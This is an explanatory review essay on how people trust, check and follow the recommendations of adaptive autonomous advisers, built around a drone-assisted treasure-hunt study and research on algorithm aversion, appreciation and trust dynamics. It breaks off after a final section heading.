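# Trust and reliance on adaptive autonomous advisers under uncertainty, and the role of justification

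## Trust, reliance, adaptive autonomy and justification

An adaptive autonomous adviser recommends actions to a person and revises its recommendations, or its own share of the work, as new information arrives. A simple example is a navigation app that reroutes a driver around a new traffic jam. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study when people follow such advice, when they check it first, and how they respond when it comes with reasons. Some of their findings appear to conflict only because studies define "trust", "adaptive" and "justification" differently.

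Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a treasure-hunt game around the following scenario. A searcher on the ground has to dig up buried targets before time runs out. Drones fly overhead with detectors that sometimes fire over empty ground and sometimes miss a target. After each pass, the system updates a map of the probability that each square holds a target, computes the best route from that map, and shows it on the searcher's display. The searcher can follow the route or ignore it. After running east for several minutes, the route suddenly reverses and leads back over ground the searcher has just crossed. The researchers expect such a sudden change to seem strange to the searcher, who will probably disregard it.

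Nothing need have gone wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the map put the eastern site at 30 percent and the western one at 20. The detector fires over 80 percent of targets and, falsely, over 20 percent of empty squares. A drone passes over the eastern site and its detector stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of a target in the east becomes

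(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

That puts half the probability in the west, so if the walks are about equally long, the best route now runs west. The searcher, who saw none of this, has an expectation mismatch, a difference between what a person expected the system to recommend and what it recommends.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers have defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention and even a kind of behaviour. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe the review as the most cited work on the subject but prefer to define trust more broadly as confidence in an entity, which can include confidence that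 it will finish a task even when nobody is directly vulnerable to it. The difference matters for laboratory work, where people rarely have much to lose. Players in the treasure hunt, for example, earned a base payment of $3 plus five cents for each treasure.

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude to keep it distinct from reliance, which is a behaviour. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The searcher believes that the last three routes led to targets, feels that the drones will help, intends to follow the next route, and then walks it. Reliance is the last step, in which a person acts on the system's output in place of their own judgement. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of using the system can all affect whether trust leads to reliance,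 so a researcher who treats trust as a behaviour will mistake their effects for effects of trust.

People can rely on an adviser they distrust, and they can also trust one without relying on it. One searcher distrusts the drones after two empty holes this morning, but the light is going and she does not have the ten minutes it would take to compare the western site with her own notes, so she follows their advice and walks west. Another searcher thinks the drones are excellent but still digs where he thinks best, because he likes the work and wants to stay in practice. Lee and See describe something close to his case, in which the effort of engaging the automation outweighs its benefits. They also describe time pressure having the opposite effect from the one it has on her: an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it, but has no time to switch it on. A shortage of time therefore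 favours whichever option is quicker, whether or not that means relying on the automation.

This affects how much we can learn from measuring "trust". *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief on military AI, lists the methods in use: questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, analysis of facial expressions, and behavioural measures such as a person's willingness to take a system's advice. The hurried searcher would count as trusting by the behavioural measure.

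Compliance is narrower than reliance. It means following a particular recommendation, and researchers usually measure it as the share of recommendations that people follow. Luebbers and colleagues measured the percentage of a player's moves that matched the system's suggestions. This measure is sensible, but it counts players as compliant even when they would have made the suggested move anyway. The literature on alarms has an older pair of definitions, which Lee and See attribute to Joachim Meyer. He used "compliance" for acting when a warning sounds and "reliance" for taking no action while a system indicates that all is well.

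Scrutiny means checking a recommendation against evidence or alternatives before acting on it. It is separate from both trust and compliance. A searcher advised to go west can study the map and then go west, or refuse without looking at anything.

### Calibration

Whether more trust is good depends on the system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, and both have had serious consequences. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With an adviser, the corresponding behavioural errors are over-reliance,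 which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

A person can be right about a system on average and still misjudge when to rely on it. Lee and See therefore add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A searcher with poor resolution trusts a nearly useless detector almost as much as a very good one. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. When an adviser keeps changing, specificity in time is the hardest to achieve, because trust that was appropriate for the drones an hour ago may not be appropriate after a sensor has iced over.

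Good calibration helps the searcher judge when advice is worth checking, but it does not make every decision correct. If the drones are right four times in five and the searcher trusts them exactly that much, following every route still means following wrong advice one time in five.

Trust calibration is also hard to measure, because a researcher needs independent evidence of the system's performance to compare with the person's trust. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated one system of their own choosing. People who felt that their trust matched the system's performance also reported relying on it more. Rehman had no performance data and acknowledges that the survey measures perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. Someone who overestimates a poor system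 could still report that their trust matches its performance.

### Two senses of adaptive autonomy

In its broadest use, adaptive autonomy means that the system itself changes its advice, or how much it does alone, as conditions change. These two kinds of change are quite different. Luebbers and colleagues use the term in a paper about revised advice, in which the recommended route changes as new sensor readings arrive but the searcher still does all the walking and digging.

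Elsewhere the term usually refers to the division of work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe automation that starts without explicit input from the operator, in response to mission events or the operator's performance or physiological state. They cite a study of military air traffic controllers who had a decision aid for planning aircraft descents. The aid was always on in one condition and came on only above a set traffic density in another, where the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lighter workload. *Test Agents* (2018), a software-testing paper, applies the same idea to programs that change their own level of autonomy. An agent that can finish a task alone now may need another agent's help later, when its resources run low. In the search, the equivalent would be a system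 that starts choosing the dig sites itself once the searcher has missed several changes on the map.

In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) criticised earlier classifications for covering mostly who does which task. Their own scheme adds changes in when tasks happen, how the system and the user exchange information, and what information the display contains. This wider scheme still has no obvious place for revised advice. Its "content" category covers changes such as a car's map showing more detail in town than on the motorway, which alter the display but not the recommended road.

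In adaptable autonomy, by contrast, the person sets the level of autonomy. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a trade-off between adaptive and adaptable designs. An adaptive system, which reassigns work by itself, may become unpredictable, and operators who value their manual skill may refuse to accept its authority. An adaptable one is easier to predict but gives the operator another decision to make, often at the busiest moment. Mixed-initiative systems try to combine the two designs. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes one arrangement in which the system changes the level of autonomy under hard time constraints and the human changes it the rest of the time.

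A searcher given a new route wonders whether it is better than the old one, but if the system takes over the choice of dig sites, the searcher wonders who is in charge and what is left to do. An experiment on the descent aid is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a reversed route, even though both systems are called "adaptive".

### Three sources of uncertainty

A searcher might hesitate over the new line partly because the state of the world is hidden. Nobody will know whether a target lies under the eastern square until someone digs. The drones keep flying because more observation reduces this kind of uncertainty.

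Sensors and models can also be unreliable, and the system's own calculation takes their reliability as given. In the example above, the route reversed because the system assumed that the detector fires for 80 percent of targets. If the true figure is 50 percent, silence over the eastern site lowers the probability there only from 30 percent to about 21, still slightly above the western site's 20, and a system with the correct figure would have left the route unchanged. The searcher cannot discover this error from the map, only from a test of the detector or a record of how earlier advice turned out.

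A third source of uncertainty is events that nobody can predict well, however good the map, such as a path flooding or a trench collapsing. Luebbers and colleagues' task model allows for all three sources: the targets are out of sight, the sensor readings are noisy, and the effects of actions are partly random.

The three are easy to confuse after the event. If the searcher walks west, digs and finds nothing, the detector might be faulty, but when the chance of a find is 20 percent, sound advice also leads to an empty hole four times in five. "Over-reliance" is therefore an ambiguous term, since advice can be right on the evidence and still turn out badly. A study that scores advice by its outcome will sometimes record over-reliance where one that scores it by the evidence would record appropriate reliance.

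### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how or why a system produced an output, whereas a justification gives reasons for thinking that a recommendation or action is right or reasonable. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of the act. "The detector gave no signal over the eastern site, so the estimate there fell to 10 percent" explains the new route. "The western site offers twice the chance of a find" justifies it, even for a searcher who never learned where the figures came from.

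A single sentence can do both jobs, and Luebbers and colleagues base their types of justification on that overlap. An environment-based justification shows the evidence about the world that changed the advice. A policy, in this field, is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and a policy-based justification compares the expected results of following the new advice and the old. In their example, an algorithm that recommends a site for a wind turbine could show the average wind speed at each candidate site, which is environment-based, or the power a turbine at each site would produce in a year, which is policy-based. They grant that the policy-based kind offers no insight into the system's rationale, but it is appealing because people can easily compare the end results.

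Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the one that produced the output. If the route turned west because the drones were low on battery and had to stay near their base, a message that gave the odds of finding targets as the reason might be right about those odds and still be unfaithful.

Two definitions of justification matter most for the evidence on trust. Luebbers and colleagues define justifications as explanations timed to an expectation mismatch, "with the intent of convincing or influencing a human agent". Under this definition, the sentence about the western site is a justification when the line has just flipped, but only an explanation during an uneventful stretch. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips say that a justification tells people why the agent acted and which norms and values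 the action upheld. "The route avoids the nearest site because the ground there is unstable, and your safety comes before another find" would qualify. "The western site offers twice the chance of a find" would qualify at most for someone who already shares the goal. Malle and Phillips are interested in trust repair, an attempt to restore trust after an error, a refusal or another disappointment, in cases where a robot has had to break one norm to keep another.

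Luebbers and colleagues cite earlier work that uses "justification" differently. There, a justification explains why a decision is good or bad but need not describe how the system reached it.

The choice of definition limits what each set of results can show. The treasure hunt tested whether players moved as the drones recommended, in a game where the drones were usually right and nobody's values were at stake. Players received every justification at a moment of mismatch, so the results can show how the content of a justification matters but not how the same justification would work at other times. Malle and Phillips, in three experiments with 3,596 participants, tested whether justifications made people disapprove less of a robot and trust it more after it had acted against a norm. A reason that reduces blame in that setting may not persuade a treasure hunter to follow a drone's recommendation.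 Similarly, comparing expected finds may not help when someone thinks the robot acted wrongly.

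## Why recommendations are checked when uncertainty is high

When the recommended route suddenly reverses, a searcher can follow the new route, ignore it, or stop and look for a reason. Luebbers and colleagues doubt that she will simply follow it. They argue that an adviser has no need to justify a recommendation if nothing of consequence depends on it, or if people generally accept the adviser's recommendations without scrutiny. In most uses of adaptive autonomy, they write, the second condition rarely holds, "especially in high uncertainty environments". Much of their case against an adviser that never gives reasons depends on this claim.

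The intuitive idea that uncertainty makes people wary of advice conflates the prediction that they will examine the advice with the prediction that they will reject it. The difference matters to designers because a justification may help someone who is checking the advice but do nothing for someone who has already rejected it.

### Where the two conditions come from

Luebbers and colleagues took the conditions from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which covers how to define and test interpretability, the ability to explain a system in terms that a human can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when researchers have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that we trust its decisions even though it is imperfect.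 Their examples were ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which they described as working without human intervention. Collision avoidance can meet only the second condition, since the consequences of failure are enormous.

Later researchers changed the wording of the validation condition. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) restated it as a decision that is "universally accepted and trusted", and Luebbers and colleagues then added "without scrutiny". A condition about a system's track record thus became one about people's attitudes, and then one about their behaviour. The three do not always match. Operators may refuse a controller with an excellent record, and drivers may follow a new navigation app that nobody has tested properly, so a lack of validation does not show that people will check a system's recommendations.

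Luebbers and colleagues cite two works for their further claim that acceptance is rare under high uncertainty. One is Rosenfeld and Richardson's paper, which sorts systems by whether explanation is unhelpful, beneficial or critical. Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that explanation is unhelpful when a robot is under full remote control, because the robot is only an extension of its operator, and unnecessary when a robot has full control and its reasons are obvious. It becomes critical when the system supports a person who makes the final decision, as in search and rescue, one of their examples. This is a reasonable argument about where explanations matter, but the paper offers a taxonomy and no experiment measuring how often rescuers accept unexplained advice. They also allow that doctors may willingly rely on a black-box diagnostic system without explanations if its record is exemplary, even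 though they count medicine among the critical uses.

In an experiment, *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022) compared types of augmented-reality guidance in a search task where participants could see only part of the situation. According to Luebbers and colleagues, participants preferred having explanations when the system's behaviour was unexpected or confusing. This is evidence that people want reasons at such moments, but weaker evidence that they scrutinise the guidance, because a person can want a reason and still follow it.

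Tracing the claim to Doshi-Velez and Kim is also difficult because they explicitly distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness, which they say creates the need for explanation. By incompleteness they mean that the problem as given to the system leaves something out. Their example of mere uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location, which may be imprecise, but engineers can quantify the imprecision and reason with it. One of their examples of incompleteness is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment.

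By this standard, a 10 percent chance of a target in the east does not need an explanation just because it is uncertain. An explanation would be useful if the system had the wrong figure for the detector's sensitivity, or if it maximised finds while the searcher also cared about staying off unstable ground. Such mistakes are probably more common in highly uncertain settings, because people understand those settings less well. But a very uncertain system can still be correctly specified, and it then needs checking less than a confident system that is badly specified.

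The treasure hunt offers some evidence, although Luebbers and colleagues designed it to compare justifications. Among the 19 players who never received a justification, moves matched the drones' suggestions 70.5 percent of the time over the whole game, but only 48.5 percent of the time on turns when the route had shifted enough to trigger a justification in the other groups. So these players tended to resist a sudden change of advice. They do not seem to have thought about it longer, though, since they took 1.85 seconds per move on those turns and 1.90 seconds over the whole game.

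These players may have had too little information to examine, since only other groups saw the odds and heatmaps. Their behaviour looks more like quick rejection than scrutiny, though the comparison is rough. A player could deviate from the new route simply because they missed the change, and the turns on which a route shifts may be unusual in other ways. The researchers also did not vary how uncertain the search was, so the drop in compliance cannot show that greater uncertainty makes people more resistant.

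### When checking pays

A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates why uncertainty need not lead to checking. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, L the loss from following wrong advice, d the chance that a check catches an error when there is one, and c the cost of checking.

Someone who follows the advice without checking loses (1 − p) × L on average. A check prevents a fraction d of that loss but always costs c. Checking therefore pays if

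(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose that a wrong route costs the searcher 100 points and a check costs 4.

| Chance that the advice is right (p) | Chance that a check catches an error (d) | Expected saving from a check | Worth a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 8 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 3 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 6 | Yes |

If the check is good, the searcher should use it whenever the advice is less than 95 percent likely to be right. Checking becomes more worthwhile as the advice becomes less dependable, which so far supports Luebbers and colleagues.

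But uncertainty can also make the check worse. If the searcher's own notes are as vague as the drones' readings, comparing the two will expose few errors. Once d falls to 0.3, checking is no longer worthwhile at p = 0.90, and becomes worthwhile again only when p falls below about 0.87. As uncertainty grows, the value of checking depends on whether the advice or the check deteriorates faster.

The two conditions that Luebbers and colleagues name are special cases of this rule. If nothing depends on the advice, L is zero, and if the adviser has earned nearly complete trust, p is close to 1. In either case, the expected saving from a check is close to nothing. Under the rule, people will also sensibly skip a check that would take too much time or effort, or catch too little. This makes the acceptance condition a problematic guide to design, because acceptance without scrutiny does not show that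 a justification is unnecessary. Searchers may follow a route without scrutiny because they have no way of judging it, and an adviser could help them a great deal by giving them something to check.

The errors a check can catch depend partly on the kind of uncertainty. A pilot can compare a suggested diversion airport with the weather report and the remaining fuel, so a check may quickly expose a serious error. For the searcher, d is often lower because she cannot tell from the map alone whether a target is there or whether the detector is faulty.

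The rule does not account for misleading checks. Suppose that when the recommended route is correct, one check in ten makes the searcher reject it, and that she loses 50 points each time. If the advice is 90 percent reliable, she loses an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 points per check to these false alarms. The good check saves 8 points, so the net saving is 3.5, which is less than checking uses up. A searcher who only partly understands a probability map might therefore do better not to use it, and more uncertainty will probably make false alarms more common.

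It also assumes that without a check she would follow the advice. She might instead reject the route without examining it because she thinks her own plan is better, so her confidence in herself matters as well as her trust in the drones. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work by Chong and colleagues suggesting that self-confidence may contribute to reliance more than confidence in the AI does. People who feel sure of their own skill may be less inclined to seek or use AI advice even when the system is demonstrably reliable. Uncertainty about the world would therefore reduce the searcher's reliance on the drones only if it lowered her confidence in them more than her confidence in herself.

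### Why people reject good forecasts in uncertain domains

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) provides the best direct evidence that uncertainty makes people turn away from algorithms. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome it forecast was harder to predict.

In the most directly relevant studies, participants made forecasts under different levels of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where the researchers worked, the algorithm always used the best available strategy. Greater uncertainty still made a perfect forecast less likely, as it would for any forecaster, and participants then chose their own predictions more often. They did this even when they recognised that the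 algorithm was more accurate on average, because they thought their own predictions had a better chance of being perfect.

Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. For example, if the felt size of an error were its square root, an error of 2 would feel like 1.4, but moving from 10 to 12 would add only 0.3. People therefore notice when an algorithm beats a person by two units in a predictable domain, but hardly feel the same advantage in an unpredictable one.

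The same curve can make people prefer a forecaster who is worse on average. Suppose an algorithm's estimate of a target's position is always off by 9 metres. A human guide is exactly right half the time and off by 25 metres the other half, for a mean error of 12.5 metres. The algorithm's error feels like √9 = 3, while the guide's feels like 0 or 5, which averages 2.5, so the guide seems better.

Participants may simply have liked making their own decisions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where algorithms generally do better. It also lists moral discomfort, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, the belief that human experts have unique knowledge, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. All of these could lead a searcher to ignore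 the drones even when the evidence is clear.

However, a desire for control does not fully explain the pattern. In one of Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, participants chose between forecasting models, and their own judgement was not an option. They would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. A desire for control would also lead people to favour their own predictions at every level of uncertainty, so it cannot by itself explain why this preference grew as the task became less predictable.

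*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) followed this up with 16 studies of how laypeople make and judge numerical predictions. One example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with higher numbers more likely. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should predict the mean, 3.2, which the generator can never produce, while one who wants the best chance of being exactly right should predict 5. Participants tended to predict the most likely outcome and to predict only possible outcomes. They also preferred predictive models built with diminishing sensitivity to error, and their preferences about error affected their decisions even when money was at stake.

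These results strengthen the case that people care more about being right than about being less wrong. They do not retest whether uncertainty drives people away from algorithms, a finding Dietvorst attributes to his earlier work with Bharti. They also do not establish where the preference comes from. Dietvorst suggests several causes, including that people remember past forecasts coarsely, as "right", "almost right" or "wrong", and that they are used to contests that reward only the best answer.

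Whether the preference is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. A manager who overestimates demand by twice as much may be left with twice as much unsold stock, and will lose money by choosing an adviser for its chance of a perfect forecast. But a searcher who can dig only one narrow hole should follow the erratic guide, because the guide finds her a target half the time, while the algorithm always misses by 9 metres and so never finds one.

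Diminishing sensitivity also applies less easily to the treasure hunt than to tasks where an adviser estimates arrival times, distances or costs. A player who digs either finds a treasure or does not, so there are no large and small errors to compare. The option with the better chance of a find should feel better, however steep or shallow the curve is. Players who ignored good advice must therefore have had some other reason, such as too much confidence in their own route.

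Even where the theory applies, it explains why people reject an algorithm's forecasts but doesn't show that they check them. Participants chose between two forecasters by comparing what they expected of each. A justification showing that the algorithm was more accurate on average might not have changed their minds, since many already believed it was.

### When people accept the advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

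They measured the result as weight on advice:

(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A participant who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then changed the guess to 152 had moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when participants thought it came from people. Participants' confidence also rose more with the algorithm label. The researchers found the same preference when participants forecast the popularity of songs and predicted how attractive one person would find another. Other researchers, asked to guess the result, had expected people to favour human advice.

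The conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti is smaller than the terms "aversion" and "appreciation" make it seem, because the two teams compared different things. Dietvorst and Bharti let participants choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's. In the photograph task, Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from other people, whose advice participants tend to discount anyway. A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer her own opinion to both. In a later experiment with 403 participants, algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

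A weight of 0.45 is also some way from full acceptance, since participants on average stayed closer to their first guess than to the advice. Logg and colleagues note that when advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the best general strategy is to average it with one's own judgement, which gives a weight of 0.50. The average of 415 guesses should normally get more weight than that, so even participants who "appreciated" the algorithm gave it too little.

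These results are compatible with people rarely accepting uncertain advice outright, but again they provide little evidence about whether people check it. Participants could look at the photograph again, but the researchers did not measure whether they did. Someone who moved halfway towards the advice may have reconsidered the evidence or may just have averaged the advice with their first answer.

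Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A trained searcher may therefore resist a reversed route more than the online players in the treasure hunt did. Her training might help her find a flaw in the route, or it might only make her more attached to her own plan.

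### Over-reliance and higher stakes

Over-reliance is harder to reconcile with the claim, because people who over-rely follow advice they have grounds to reject. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which over-reliance on AI advice persisted despite errors.

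The group had described its plans in a conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), which prints Klingbeil's name as Klingbell. The plan uses a game for two players. The first player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to the second. The researchers triple any money handed over, and the second player then keeps everything or returns half. A first player with 10 dollars can therefore keep it or risk it for a chance of getting 15 back. On average, handing over the money is profitable only if the second player returns half of it in more than two out of three cases.

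In one round, the first player receives advice based on the new partner's past decisions. The advice appears to come from either an AI or a human expert, and a control group receives none. Advice to hand money to a partner who has usually kept it goes against what most people would think. The researchers planned to treat following such advice as a sign of overtrust, because players had no experience suggesting that the adviser knew better than they did.

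The design makes the advice unusually easy to check because the player can compare it with the partner's record. Under the checking rule, people should therefore check it. If many of them follow the advice anyway, the effort of checking is unlikely to be the reason. They may think that an AI can see something in the record that they cannot, or they may be glad to hand over the responsibility. Nobody can know in advance what the partner will do, so advice that looks wrong could still turn out to be right.

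The strength of the experiment's evidence is less clear. Fike and colleagues give neither the sample size nor the share of players who followed bad advice. They also describe reliance falling less than trust after errors, which implies that participants received advice more than once, but the abstract describes a single piece of advice. The researchers may have changed the design before they ran the final study. As described, the experiment supports the conclusion that people sometimes over-rely on AI advice under uncertainty, but it doesn't show how often.

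A student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, gave participants advice on risky financial decisions, from ChatGPT in half of the trials and from another participant in the rest. Participants had a time limit in the second half of the experiment. Under the checking rule, time pressure makes checking harder and so might lead people to follow more advice unchecked. Neither the adviser nor the time limit had a significant effect. The thesis says its way of creating mental load, its changes to an earlier design or its sample may explain this, so the result is only weak evidence against the rule.

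Higher stakes should have the opposite effect from time pressure, because a larger L makes a check more valuable. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) that compared advice from humans and AI at different levels of risk. Under high risk, trust in the AI declined relative to trust in the human adviser. Risk affected people's stated trust more than their reliance, which shifted only partly. Fike and colleagues again report no sample size or effect size.

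This could mean that people checked the AI's advice more carefully when the risk was high, found it acceptable and followed it, but it could equally mean that they felt uneasy and followed it anyway. Measuring how often people follow advice cannot show which happened. The meaning of "high risk" is also uncertain. Fike and colleagues point out that in several of the studies they reviewed, the risk was part of the experimental framing and had no material consequences. A participant who only reads that a decision is dangerous has less reason to check the advice than someone who will be hurt if the decision goes wrong.

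People may also treat advice to act differently from advice to hold back. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues gave participants AI recommendations on risky bets. The recommendations improved performance, but participants gave them less weight than they deserved. When the AI was more reliable, participants' reliance increased but their compliance did not. The researchers seem to use these terms in Meyer's sense, where reliance means following advice to hold back and compliance means following advice to act. They concluded that the AI was mainly useful for helping people decide when to pass on a bet.

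If that reading is correct, greater reliability made people more willing to hold back when the AI advised it, but no more willing to bet on its advice, possibly because a bad bet produces a visible loss while a missed opportunity is easier to overlook. A searcher might accept "do not dig here" more readily than "turn round and dig over there", even if the drones assigned equal confidence to both.

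### A narrower claim

Luebbers and colleagues are probably right that people with a plan of their own often resist advice in uncertain situations. Dietvorst and Bharti's results support this for numerical forecasts, and the treasure hunters' response to a changed route is consistent with it. But in both cases people declined advice, and neither team recorded whether anyone examined it first.

The claim is better stated conditionally. People have good reason to check uncertain advice when errors would be serious and they have a practical check that is likely to expose them. Without such a check, they will tend to rely on whichever judgement they already favour. A searcher will ignore the drones if she is confident in her own route and follow them if she is lost. The experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues suggests that people may follow bad advice even when a reasonable check is available.

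The treasure hunt would be a good place to test this. Researchers could vary how noisy the detectors are and let players give up a turn to open the probability map, recording separately how often they opened it and how often they followed the route. If high uncertainty simply leads to scrutiny, players should open the map more often as the detectors get worse. If they behave as the checking rule recommends, they may open it more often at first, then less often once the map is too vague to help them spot a bad route.

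## How trust and reliance change as the system changes

Whether advice is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be right, which a searcher usually has to estimate from how earlier advice turned out. Most models of how trust changes with experience assume that the system stays the same. An adaptive adviser's reliability is harder to estimate because much of its record may date from before its last change.

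### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a number between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, a and b. Good experiences add to a and bad ones add to b. Expected trust is the mean of the curve:

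a / (a + b)

The starting values of a and b represent a person's initial attitude toward the system. Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to b. For example, the searcher might start with a = 4 and b = 2, with a weight of 1 for each success and 3 for each failure.

| Experience so far | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
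| Three successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Then one failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Then eleven successes | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

One failure more than cancels three successes, and the searcher needs eleven more successes to get back to where she was.

The heavier weight on failures is only part of the reason. If both weights were 1 and her trust were at 0.78, a success would raise it to 0.80 and a failure would lower it to 0.70, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. A researcher who sees trust drop sharply after a failure therefore has to estimate the weights before concluding that people give failures extra weight.

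Guo and Yang used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how much weight a detector's successes and failures each had in people's trust. The 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. A detector that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes.

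The model's typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that Guo and Yang adapted for the comparison. To make these predictions, the model used each person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

Some people did not fit the model well. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A long run of good routes might do little to raise the trust of a searcher like them.

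### Whether failures count for more than successes

Guo and Yang cite earlier studies, including one by Manzey and colleagues, in which automation failures affected trust more than successes did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that errors damage trust in algorithms. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results, some did both, and the rest did neither. All then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

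Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The aversion also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and in a task where human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

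These results are weaker evidence for the Beta model's unequal weights than they first appear. Participants saw the forecasting model's good and bad forecasts together, so the studies cannot separate the effect of a failure from that of a success. Some participants may also have started with expectations that no forecaster could meet. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the forecasting model to place 30 of the 50 US states in exactly the right rank for airline passengers, but it could place only about 6. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. Someone that optimistic at the start will lose trust even if failures and successes have equal weight.

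But the correction of inflated expectations does not explain why people then chose the worse forecaster. They also expected far too much of human forecasts, and those expectations also fell by about half with experience, yet their confidence in the human hardly changed. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's. Guo and Yang provide more direct evidence that a failure outweighs a success from the same machine, though their estimates come from only 39 people.

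The study of airline passengers also complicates Dietvorst and Bharti's later explanation that people choose their own forecasts for a better chance of being perfect. On average, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among those who thought so, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had. The hope of a perfect forecast may explain some rejections of algorithms, but it can't explain why these participants chose the model less often after seeing it err.

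### When an old record misleads

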